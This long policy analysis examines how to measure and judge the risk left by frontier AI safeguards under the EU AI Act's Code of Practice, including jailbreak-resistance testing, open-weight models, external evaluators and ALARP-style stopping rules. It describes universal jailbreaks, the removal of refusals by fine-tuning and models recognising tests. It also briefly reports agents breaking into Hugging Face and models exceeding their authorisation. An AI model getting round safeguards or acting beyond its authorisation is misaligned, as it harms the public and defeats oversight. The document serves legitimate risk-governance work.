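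The last term of the calculation is even harder to estimate, because a forbidden answer may be wrong, or useless to the person who receives it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, found that non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group that had only the internet. The probability of success rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean 34% of the AI group, not 47%. A person who can write a protocol may still lack the materials or the practical skill to carry it out.

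The number of attempts is also uncertain, because a developer's records include only the attempts it detected. These errors multiply, so if each of the three terms could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

### How much effort safeguards withstand

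AISI avoids some of these problems by measuring how long an expert needs to defeat a system's safeguards. Its testers pose as attackers and look for a "universal jailbreak", one that works across a range of malicious requests to the same model. By December 2025 they had found one in every system they had tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide. A safeguard can therefore delay an expert for a long time but give almost no protection once it is broken.

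Safeguards now take longer to defeat, at least for some systems. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. Its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards, using an already public weakness. The later model took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

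This is real progress, but seven hours is about one working day, which would hardly hinder a well-funded group. The improvement probably matters most against people with little expertise, who are also those a model could help most with known biological weapons.

The comparison also comes from one of the best-defended areas. Elsewhere, AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that the same model's safeguards were often much easier to bypass on requests unrelated to biology. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, models' scores on a standard capability benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the difference to the effort companies put into their defences. Assessors should therefore be wary of applying a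 result to another model, another kind of misuse or another way of accessing the same model.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers could automate the work too, they might mainly need computing power or access to accounts rather than skilled labour.

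### What developers have reported

OpenAI tests its models against a collection of jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests. It reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a reduction of almost four-fifths. OpenAI attributes the improvement to better refusal training. It also uses classifiers and looks for misuse afterwards, so the share of real attacks that succeed could be much lower than 8.5%. That share could also be higher if real attackers use methods missing from the collection.

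OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against Astra and also ran new rounds of automated attacks. The reruns show whether earlier fixes still work, and the new attacks are better evidence of how the model would respond to unfamiliar attacks.

Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5 come closer to the comparison that the Model Report requires. Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic also offers to vetted users, with fewer restrictions, as Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tests of skills such as writing exploits. Fable 5's classifiers removed most of this added capability by detecting the cybersecurity tasks and passing them to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 scored about the same as the older model.

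That result shows that the classifiers work as planned on ordinary test tasks, but not how they perform when someone is trying to evade them. CyberScoop reported that internal and external testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that Anthropic did not specify whether they had found partial ones. A partial jailbreak could be enough for an attacker who needs help with only one difficult step.

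Measuring how much risk a mitigation removes is hard partly because developers have no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic pointed this out in July 2026 and proposed one. Two months later it reported finding no "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. An assessor can't tell from that statement how many less severe jailbreaks Anthropic found, and can't compare it with other developers' statements until they adopt the same scale.

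The strongest evidence may also be about a version of the safeguard that nobody uses. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype of its classifiers withstood thousands of hours of human attacks. A later, more practical version showed similar robustness on synthetic evaluations, but this is weaker evidence because human attackers can invent attacks that the tests don't include.

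Anthropic has handled some of this uncertainty cautiously. It kept a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers because the model was more capable, and accepted that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless work. For biology, it concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, and kept the safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

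In a manipulation test that involved running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's risk tiers. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed so easy that it couldn't distinguish between strong models, and because the targets were simulated people. Without knowing how dangerous the unprotected model is, a developer can't calculate how much risk its safeguards remove.

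### A worked example: two layers against biological misuse

Developers usually combine several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. In an invented example, people make 1,000 attempts a year to get a hosted model to help with a biological weapon. The first layer, refusal training, stops 90% of them. The second layer, a classifier, stops 95% of attempts when the developer tests it separately.

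If the two layers fail independently, the classifier also stops 95% of the attempts that got past the refusal training. But wording that gets a request past the refusal training may also make it more likely to get past the classifier. The table shows the result if the classifier stops only 60% of those attempts.

| | Independent failures | Shared weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
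| Attempts that pass the refusal training | 100 | 100 |
| Share of these that the classifier stops | 95% | 60% |
| Attempts that pass both layers | 5 | 40 |
| Share of all attempts stopped | 99.5% | 96% |

Testing each layer separately might not reveal shared weaknesses. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attempts, 100 fool the refusal training and the classifier misses 50. The classifier has a 95% success rate whether those 50 are spread evenly or 40 of them are among the 100 that fooled the refusal training, but in the second case eight times as many attempts get past both layers. To detect this, the developer has to test the layers together, or test the classifier on attempts that have already got past the refusal training.

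This difference can determine whether the developer may release the model. If the developer's acceptance criteria require removing 99% of the risk, as in the earlier example of a company with a limit of 1 in 10,000, the layers would be enough if they were independent but not if they shared weaknesses.

Even this assumes that every attempt is equally dangerous. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 attempts come from people with laboratory training, and each of those attempts is ten times as likely to cause harm as any other. If all 40 successful attempts come from this group, the safeguards stop 96% of attempts but remove only about 72% of the risk. Skilled attackers may well be overrepresented among those who get through, so the share of attempts blocked will often overstate how much risk the safeguards remove.

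The size of the test also limits what a developer can conclude. Suppose testers send 300 requests that are representative of real attacks, and the safeguards stop all of them. Safeguards with a true failure rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so at 95% confidence the test can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%, or 10 successful attempts a year in this example.

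As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate consistent with a test that finds no failures is three divided by the number of attempts. To show a failure rate below 0.2%, a developer would need about 1,500 attempts without a failure. The calculation also requires the attempts to be representative of real attacks, which is hard to achieve because attackers change their approach when something stops working. A few days of skilled, adaptive attacks may therefore reveal more than thousands of fixed prompts, although their results can't be used to calculate a failure rate in this way.

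### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Users can then switch off any separate filters, and AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded. If it later finds the risk unacceptable, the Code's options of restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model will do little about those copies.

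An assessor should therefore give almost no credit for refusals and filters in an open-weight model, and ask what the model can do without them. The main alternative to these safeguards is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it.

The evidence on filtering training data is mixed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported that language models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of further training designed to restore the dangerous knowledge. Such resistance is a considerable obstacle for an amateur. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering gives less protection against someone who already has documents containing it.

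Filtering training data has had less encouraging results in specialised biological models, which work with DNA or protein sequences. Most of these models are probably outside the Code's scope, but they are a useful test of the method. In October 2026 AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that further training could in some cases quickly restore the knowledge that filtering had removed. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries rather than blocking them, and warns that general-purpose AI can help people remove such safeguards.

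A developer could still use filtering to keep an open-weight model within its acceptance criteria, provided that before release it makes a serious attempt to restore the filtered knowledge and then tests the model. It would also have to allow for attackers having better tools a year later.

Open-weight models also affect how long the safeguards on hosted models remain useful. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A strong safeguard on a hosted model may therefore keep a capability from attackers for only about half a year. Defenders can use this delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. A single figure for the risk removed at launch doesn't capture how quickly that benefit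 fades.

### Why assessments of biological risk are hard to compare

The AI Office often can't tell from companies' Model Reports whose safeguards against biological risk are stronger. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (19 October 2026), a report by specialists in AI safety, governance and biosecurity, attributes this to the discretion that the current rules give providers over how they evaluate, document and report these risks.

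Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. If one company compares novices who use its model with novices who use a search engine, and another compares its model's answers with those of experts, their results cannot be compared directly. Companies also concentrate on the standard public version of a model and pay less consistent attention to other versions, such as those offered to vetted users. Mythos 5.1, for instance, has the same weights as Fable 5.1, but Anthropic relaxes its life-science safeguards for approved researchers. A test of Fable 5.1's filters does not show whether that arrangement is safe, because its safety depends on how well Anthropic checks and supervises the researchers. Finally, the AI Office has little insight into how companies monitor and respond to worrying findings, before or after release.

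GovAI makes nine recommendations and prioritizes five. Providers should evaluate the risks of access for vetted users, and set up processes for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological risks after release. They should report how well their safeguards work and withstand attack. Each capability threshold should lead to a named response, and providers should report in a standard format how much their models help people with biological work. Some of the nine would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

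An earlier report, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026), explains in more detail what companies should publish about safeguards. They would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and the share of harmless requests blocked by mistake, since a filter could stop every attack by refusing all questions about biology. They would also report how easily testers could bypass the safeguards and how well the model performed after a bypass. A bypass that leaves the model giving incoherent, inaccurate answers is less dangerous than one that restores its full ability.

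The June report also recommends separate results for each major version of a service, and stronger safeguards the more help a model gives, even within the same capability tier. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine the results into a judgement of which attackers a service can withstand. GovAI acknowledges that today's evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release.

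Shared benchmarks would make comparison much easier, but developers could tune their safeguards to pass them. Evaluators could reduce this problem by keeping part of each test secret and regularly replacing that part. The AI Office is already paying for tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the Office, as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. GovAI also belongs to the consortium, so it has some stake in how this kind of testing develops.

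### What independent evaluators add

Developers run most of these tests themselves, on products they want to sell. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that outside assessors add independence, credibility and a wider range of methods, and help find risks that a developer may miss.

Using a range of methods can matter even when the developer is honest. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which prompted the company to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorisation. In September it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The same month, AISI published its own simulations, in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (code that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be correct,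 because the tests were different, but someone who had seen only OpenAI's result might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

The Code generally requires outside evaluations before release, in addition to the developer's own. It makes two exceptions. The first is for "similarly safe or safer" models. The second is for a signatory that can't find qualified evaluators, even though it started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified those it identified. In the second case, the signatory must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which in practice should mean a larger safety margin.

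The exemption for a failed search makes sense while there are few qualified evaluators, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that nobody would accept. The Code does not explicitly address this case. The AI Office could request the terms and check whether other developers had hired evaluators for the same risk.

Evaluators also need enough access to do the work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they often get limited access, little information and not much time, which makes their results less rigorous. The paper also criticises the Code for not specifying what "appropriate" access means. Appendix 3.4 gives examples, including access to the model's written reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards, but only where these are appropriate. The version with few safeguards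 is particularly important for measuring mitigations, because an evaluator who sees only the protected model can't tell whether it failed to help because a safeguard worked or because the model lacked the capability.

After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as similarly safe or safer are exempt. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. These rules make it harder for a company to suppress an embarrassing result.

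Under the Code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. It must also have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security. The AI Office has begun to turn these conditions into a scoring system, which it presented to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* similarly says that evaluators should have both subject knowledge and testing skills, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

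Financial independence will probably be the hardest condition to score, because developers often pay for the evaluations. A single fee doesn't necessarily make an evaluator dependent, but a small firm that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Participants suggested clarifying the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office responded in a 21 October report and noted that its views may change as the field develops.

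## Deciding when further risk reduction may stop

Once an assessor has an estimate of the remaining risk, they must decide whether the developer has done enough. A developer can nearly always add one more safeguard, such as another classifier or a stricter check on new accounts. There are four rules, in common use or under discussion, for when the developer may stop, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same safeguard.

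### Four stopping rules

Under a *fixed threshold*, the developer must bring the risk below a set level, whatever that costs, and may then stop. American aviation works this way. Ziosi and colleagues cite a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. An assessor needs a trustworthy estimate of the total risk to apply such a limit, and AI developers have nothing comparable to the decades of records on parts and flights that aircraft engineers use. A threshold also gives a company no reason to take a cheap precaution once the risk is below it.

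An assessor can apply a duty to reduce risk *as far as technically feasible* without estimating probabilities. The assessor only has to know which safeguards work, and the developer must then adopt all of them, regardless of cost. But this duty has no natural stopping point. Read literally, it could keep a useful model off the market, because a developer can always remove a dangerous capability by not offering it.

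*Cost-benefit analysis* requires a safeguard only if its expected benefit at least equals its cost. The assessor has to know the cost, how much the safeguard reduces the chance of harm, and the monetary value of the harm, including any deaths. Ziosi and colleagues consider the method poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. The method also gives a euro of the company's money the same weight as a euro of harm to strangers, although only the company chose to create the risk.

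The fourth rule is to reduce risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. The developer must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Applying this rule takes the same information as cost-benefit analysis, plus a judgement about how much disproportion is gross, on which a company and its regulator can easily disagree. ALARP alone also does not specify what to do when every practicable safeguard is in place and the risk is still intolerable, so regulators usually combine it with a threshold.

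### ALARP in British safety law

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which arose from a death in a coal mine. A 1911 Act required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground travelling road. According to CASCAIDr's summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner who breached this duty was liable unless they could prove that preventing the breach had not been "reasonably practicable".

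In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith called "reasonably practicable" "a narrower term than 'physically possible'". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avoid it, and was excused only if the two were grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

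The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, bases its guidance for inspectors on this judgment. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* starts from the presumption that the employer will adopt the measure, and the employer has to show why it should not. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

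UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views that a pipeline industry body circulated, expresses the test as a formula. A company may reject a measure if:

costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor

A factor of 1 would amount to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The factor rises with the size of the risk, among other things, but HSE has no algorithm for setting it and expects people to argue for a figure that suits the circumstances. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* tries to reconcile this bias towards safety with conventional cost-benefit analysis, under which nobody should pay more for a safety improvement than it is worth.

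HSE lets a company count installation, running costs and lost productivity as costs of a measure, but the company must subtract any savings the measure brings. HSE ignores whether the company can afford the measure, because it wants to treat all companies alike. This is stricter than the approach of Mougan and colleagues, who would weigh the burden of an evaluation against the provider's size and capacity. If several options pass the test, the company must take the one that leaves the least risk, even when another is much cheaper.

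In most cases nobody does the calculation. Inspectors compare what a company does with recognised good practice, and they turn to first principles when a technology is too new to have established good practice. HSE warns against two assumptions that are also tempting in AI: that a practice meets ALARP just because everyone in an industry follows it, and that a higher standard is compulsory for all companies just because a few have chosen it.

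HSE accepts that an old plant may remain riskier than a new one, because adding a safeguard later can cost far more than designing it in. The same reasoning could apply to dangerous material in a model's training data. Removing it is fairly cheap before training, but afterwards the developer may have to train the model again.

### HSE's bands

HSE combines ALARP with two thresholds. This approach came from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose 1986 report recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so for nuclear power (HSE, 1988) and extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues) describes the resulting three regions, which companies still widely use.

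| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must change or stop, save in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the two limits | The company must adopt every reasonably practicable measure |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE does not usually press for more |

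These figures would be misleading for frontier AI because they describe the risk to one person. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people in the EU, which has about 450 million inhabitants. The average person's yearly risk of dying in such an attack is about 1 in 45 million, which falls in the table's broadly acceptable range. Yet few people would call a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths broadly acceptable.

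HSE therefore considers large accidents separately, on the grounds that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The attack in this example would easily exceed that limit. A developer that used HSE's figures in its acceptance criteria would need to include the one for large accidents.

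### An example: a €20 million safeguard

The numbers here are invented. A safeguard costs €20 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a €5 billion harm from 0.4% to 0.1%. Its expected benefit is:

(0.4% − 0.1%) × €5 billion = €15 million a year

The safeguard fails a plain cost-benefit test because it costs more than it is expected to save. ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3 requires it, because the developer must then spend up to €45 million for an expected benefit of €15 million. If both probabilities are ten times lower, the expected benefit is €1.5 million and ALARP could require spending at most €4.5 million, so neither rule requires the safeguard.

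The table adds a case with probabilities ten times higher, and a fixed threshold of 0.2% a year.

| Yearly chance of harm, without and with the safeguard | Expected benefit | Fixed threshold of 0.2% | Technically feasible | ALARP, factor of 3 | Cost-benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 1% | €150 million | Required, but not enough | Required | Required | Required |
| 0.4% and 0.1% | €15 million | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
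| 0.04% and 0.01% | €1.5 million | Not required | Required | Not required | Not required |

The rows differ only in their probabilities, which nobody can estimate well. ALARP stops requiring the safeguard if it lowers the yearly chance of harm by less than about 0.13 percentage points (€20 million ÷ 3 ÷ €5 billion). No existing test could show a developer whether its safeguard is just above or just below that line. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction, as in the earlier calculation of expected attacks, the benefit could be between €0.6 million and €405 million.

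The disproportion factor can make this worse. HSE holds that larger risks justify larger factors, so an assessor who believes the low probabilities will probably also choose a low factor. One doubtful estimate would then affect the answer twice. HSE argues that giving more weight to safety as the risk grows partly compensates for imprecision. But it concedes in a footnote that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences, which describes most of the harms frontier developers worry about.

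One response is to compare the two possible mistakes. If the benefit is €0.6 million, a developer that buys the safeguard wastes about €19 million a year. If it is €405 million, a developer that goes without the safeguard leaves society worse off by an expected €385 million a year. Unless the low figure is much more likely, buying looks like the safer choice. Ziosi and colleagues describe a more formal version, robust decision making, which tests each option against many plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Planners use it for climate and disaster risks, but its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

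### Catastrophic harm

ALARP becomes harder to apply when the possible harm is the end of humanity or a permanent loss of control. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss this in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. An ordinary risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and they point out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would then make the severity appear infinite. They suggest ALARP eases the problem, because the person responsible for the risk may deploy the system if limiting the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

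If a harm is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to that. Applied literally, ALARP would then require every safeguard that could possibly work, just as the technical feasibility rule does. An assessor can avoid this by giving the catastrophe a very large finite value, but the choice of value then largely decides the answer.

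ALARP is more useful here as a way of making developers justify their decisions than as a formula. A developer can list the safeguards it has not adopted and explain why it rejected each, without putting a monetary value on human extinction. Feakins and colleagues want developers to document what they have done about residual risks from the design stage until they retire the system. They criticise much existing work on AI safety cases for concentrating on release. A record that began at the design stage would also show whether the developer had passed up safeguards when they were still cheap.

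Even with such a record, a developer needs an upper limit on risk to show that the remaining chance of catastrophe is tolerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that many industries set one above the ALARP region. The limit matters more for AI than for a coal mine because the people who would bear the harm are mostly not the developer's workers or customers, and they have no say in whether the developer accepts the risk.

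### The dispute over Article 9

The AI Act never mentions ALARP. Scholars disagree about whether the idea is implicit in Article 9, which covers risk management for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run power grids.

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino called this unworkable because a provider can always do more. They based this view on medical devices, where EU law uses the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase as similar to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), and a revised European version excluded "economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices then reported that they were unsure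 where manufacturers should stop. Some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted a duty limited by reasonableness, so that an assessor could openly weigh the cost of a precaution, the usefulness it would take away and the size of the risk, much as courts do in negligence cases. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, under which a provider would reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and the remaining risk would have to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". They also suggested ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) as a possible compromise.

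One objection is that companies would weigh costs against risks themselves and would favour their own interests. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that this objection is strong, but answer that costs and risks should not carry equal weight, that assessors should resolve uncertainty in favour of caution, and that regulators and affected groups should help decide what is acceptable. A limit based on industry practice would also let companies favour themselves. They cite a January 2023 report that Google would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, a change they attribute to competition from OpenAI.

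The final Act kept "as far as technically feasible" in Article 9(5), which also requires the residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable", without the word "reasonably". But Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and Article 9(4) refers to an "appropriate balance" in implementing the measures.

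Teichmann reads this as an ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") standard, under which a provider must keep reducing risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The words "reasonably" and "appropriate balance" support this reading, but "technically feasible" weakens it because the phrase refers to engineering rather than price. Teichmann also equates Article 15's "as far as possible" with ALARP, which the Commission refused to do for medical devices. The reading is defensible, but a regulator could insist on an expensive safeguard that works, and the plainer wording would support that demand.

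Teichmann is less clear about what happens when a risk remains and no further safeguards are available. He writes that a provider should not deploy a system whose risk stays unacceptable despite state-of-the-art measures. Later he suggests that if nobody yet knows how to remove a rare cause of power cuts, the provider might argue that the risk is ALARP and "thus acceptable until new solutions emerge". HSE's bands can reconcile the two statements. The provider's argument works for a risk in the middle region, but a risk above the upper limit is unacceptable even if nobody can reduce it further.

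Little of this applies directly to general-purpose models. Article 9 covers high-risk systems, and Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers of the most advanced models to mitigate systemic risks, mentions neither technical feasibility nor acceptable residual risk. So a provider of such a model cannot rely on the word "reasonably" in Article 9(3) to limit its duty, and the AI Office cannot use Article 9(5) to require every feasible safeguard. Proportionality still applies because it is a general principle of EU law. The Code also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but only for companies that signed it. A developer that builds its own model into a high-risk system will have to comply with both articles once the rules for such systems take effect.

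### When the best safeguards are not enough

In the first row of the example, the safeguard cuts the yearly chance of harm from 4% to 1%, which is still above the developer's threshold of 0.2%. Suppose this is the best safeguard anyone knows. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This developer therefore has to stop developing, selling and using the model, even though its safeguard is state of the art.

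The developer must then make the risks acceptable before it proceeds. It must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it "as necessary", and it must also add mitigations and repeat the assessment. The words "as necessary" leave some choice of means. The developer need not withdraw the model entirely if limiting it to vetted users would bring the chance of harm below 0.2%, but it must do so if only withdrawal would achieve that, however much revenue it loses.

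The word "appropriate" leads to the same result. Under Commitment 5, the purpose of safety mitigations is to ensure that the risks are acceptable. Safeguards that leave the risk at five times the limit are not suitable for that purpose, even if no better ones exist.

Measure 4.2 is stricter here than ALARP. HSE cannot use ALARP to block a design if the essence of the business is impossible without it, though HSE expects such cases to be rare. A frontier developer might well argue that building the most capable models is the essence of its business, but the Code has no such exception. Measure 4.2 covers both development and release, so a signatory cannot keep developing the model in private. It can presumably still work on making the model safer, since the same measure requires it to add mitigations.

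A signatory must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, for instance because it plans to give the model powerful new tools. A decision that the risks are acceptable holds only while the reasons for it remain valid. Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update its Model Report if something materially undermines those reasons, such as a serious incident involving a similar model.

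The main weakness is that the signatory sets its own limit. The developer in the example could raise its limit from 0.2% to 1% and then release the model, if it could justify the change to the AI Office. A new limit that exactly matched a disappointing test result would be hard to justify.

Measure 4.2 does not bind providers that have not signed the Code, and Article 55 does not specify whether mitigating the risk as far as anyone can is enough. The AI Office could argue that it is not, because any provider that has not yet released its model can also mitigate the risk by withholding it.

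### A cheap safeguard below the threshold

The opposite problem arises when a developer is already within its limit and could easily reduce the risk further. Suppose the yearly chance of harm is 0.15%, the limit is 0.2%, and a new safeguard would lower the chance to 0.05% for €200,000 a year. If the harm would cost €5 billion, the expected benefit is €5 million a year, 25 times the cost of the safeguard. Both ALARP and plain cost-benefit analysis would require the safeguard, but it is much less clear that the Code would.

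The case for letting the developer stop rests mainly on Measure 1.2, which sets out the full assessment process in four steps. The last step is to implement mitigations "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are not determined to be acceptable", so the process ends if they are acceptable. Commitments 5 and 6 fit this reading because they describe mitigations as a means of ensuring that risks are acceptable. Once they are, a further safeguard is arguably not "necessary", so it is not part of an appropriate set.

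The case for requiring the safeguard starts with another part of Measure 1.2, which requires signatories to continuously assess risks and implement mitigations "taking into account" the results throughout a model's life. It does not limit this duty to unacceptable risks. The glossary also defines the purpose of an appropriate measure as "systemic risk assessment and/or mitigation", without mentioning acceptability. Recital (a) makes an exception for risks that a less advanced method can conclusively rule out, but it does not apply here because a 0.15% yearly chance of a €5 billion harm remains. Recital (i) also favours the reading that does more to mitigate systemic risks.

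The first reading fits the Code better. It is supported by the commitments and by the step that deals specifically with when to add mitigations, while much of the support for the second reading comes from recitals. The sentence about continuous mitigation can mean that a developer must maintain its safeguards and respond to new findings, but not that it must adopt every worthwhile improvement. If the drafters had wanted a general duty to keep reducing acceptable risks, they could have used the well-known wording of ALARP.

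In practice, the developer would still be unwise to refuse the safeguard. Its figure of 0.15% is an estimate, and the Code requires a safety margin. If the true chance could plausibly be 0.3%, the developer is not safely within its limit, and this inexpensive safeguard may be the easiest way to get there. The developer must also comply with Article 55(1)(b) itself, which sets no level of risk below which the duty to mitigate ends. The AI Office could ask why the company did not spend €200,000 to cut the chance of a €5 billion harm by two-thirds.

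The AI Office could also resolve the question in advance, through the guidance that signatories have agreed to follow when they interpret the Code. It could state that signatories should adopt a further safeguard when its cost is clearly small compared with the risk it removes. That would bring the Code close to the British combination of an upper limit and ALARP. Companies could object that such guidance adds a duty they did not sign up to.

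## Who decides in the European Union

A company and the AI Office may disagree about whether a limit on risk is too lenient or whether another safeguard is due. The company decides first, the Office can then step in, and the EU courts can review what the Office did. To illustrate with the invented cybersecurity figures used earlier, suppose a company hosts a model that can write working exploits. It decides that its safeguards must remove 70% of the risk, and it relies on account vetting, which it estimates removes 75%. The AI Office suspects that vetting removes less than that, and it also thinks the safeguards should remove 90%, which only withholding the capability would achieve.

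Better tests could settle the factual dispute over the 75%, but no test can settle the dispute over the 70%, which is about how much risk other people should have to bear.

### Inside the company

Measure 8.1 of the Code requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk and to describe the arrangement in their Frameworks.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would usually hold it |
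|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and mitigates risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risk and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking on them | An executive such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

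Banks use a similar division, in which traders are responsible for the risks they take, a separate department monitors those risks, and auditors check both groups. In the example, the head of product would be responsible for the risk from the exploit-writing model and probably also has a sales target. Under the Code, the monitoring executive should therefore not run any part of the business that creates the risk.

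None of these people has a veto under Measure 8.1. A chief risk officer who finds the 75% estimate too optimistic can tell the board, but the company decides whether the objection stops a release.

The report on these rules that the European Commission published on 28 October 2026 concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it found most in need of clarification. It also covers Measure 8.2, which requires that the people responsible get enough staff, money, information and computing power. This rule could matter more in a dispute than the organisation chart, because a monitoring team that lacks the resources to attack the vetting system cannot check the 75%. The report's checklist consists of recommendations, so a company that departs from it is not automatically in breach, but it should expect questions.

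### What the Model Report must justify

Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must contain a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin. It must also set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

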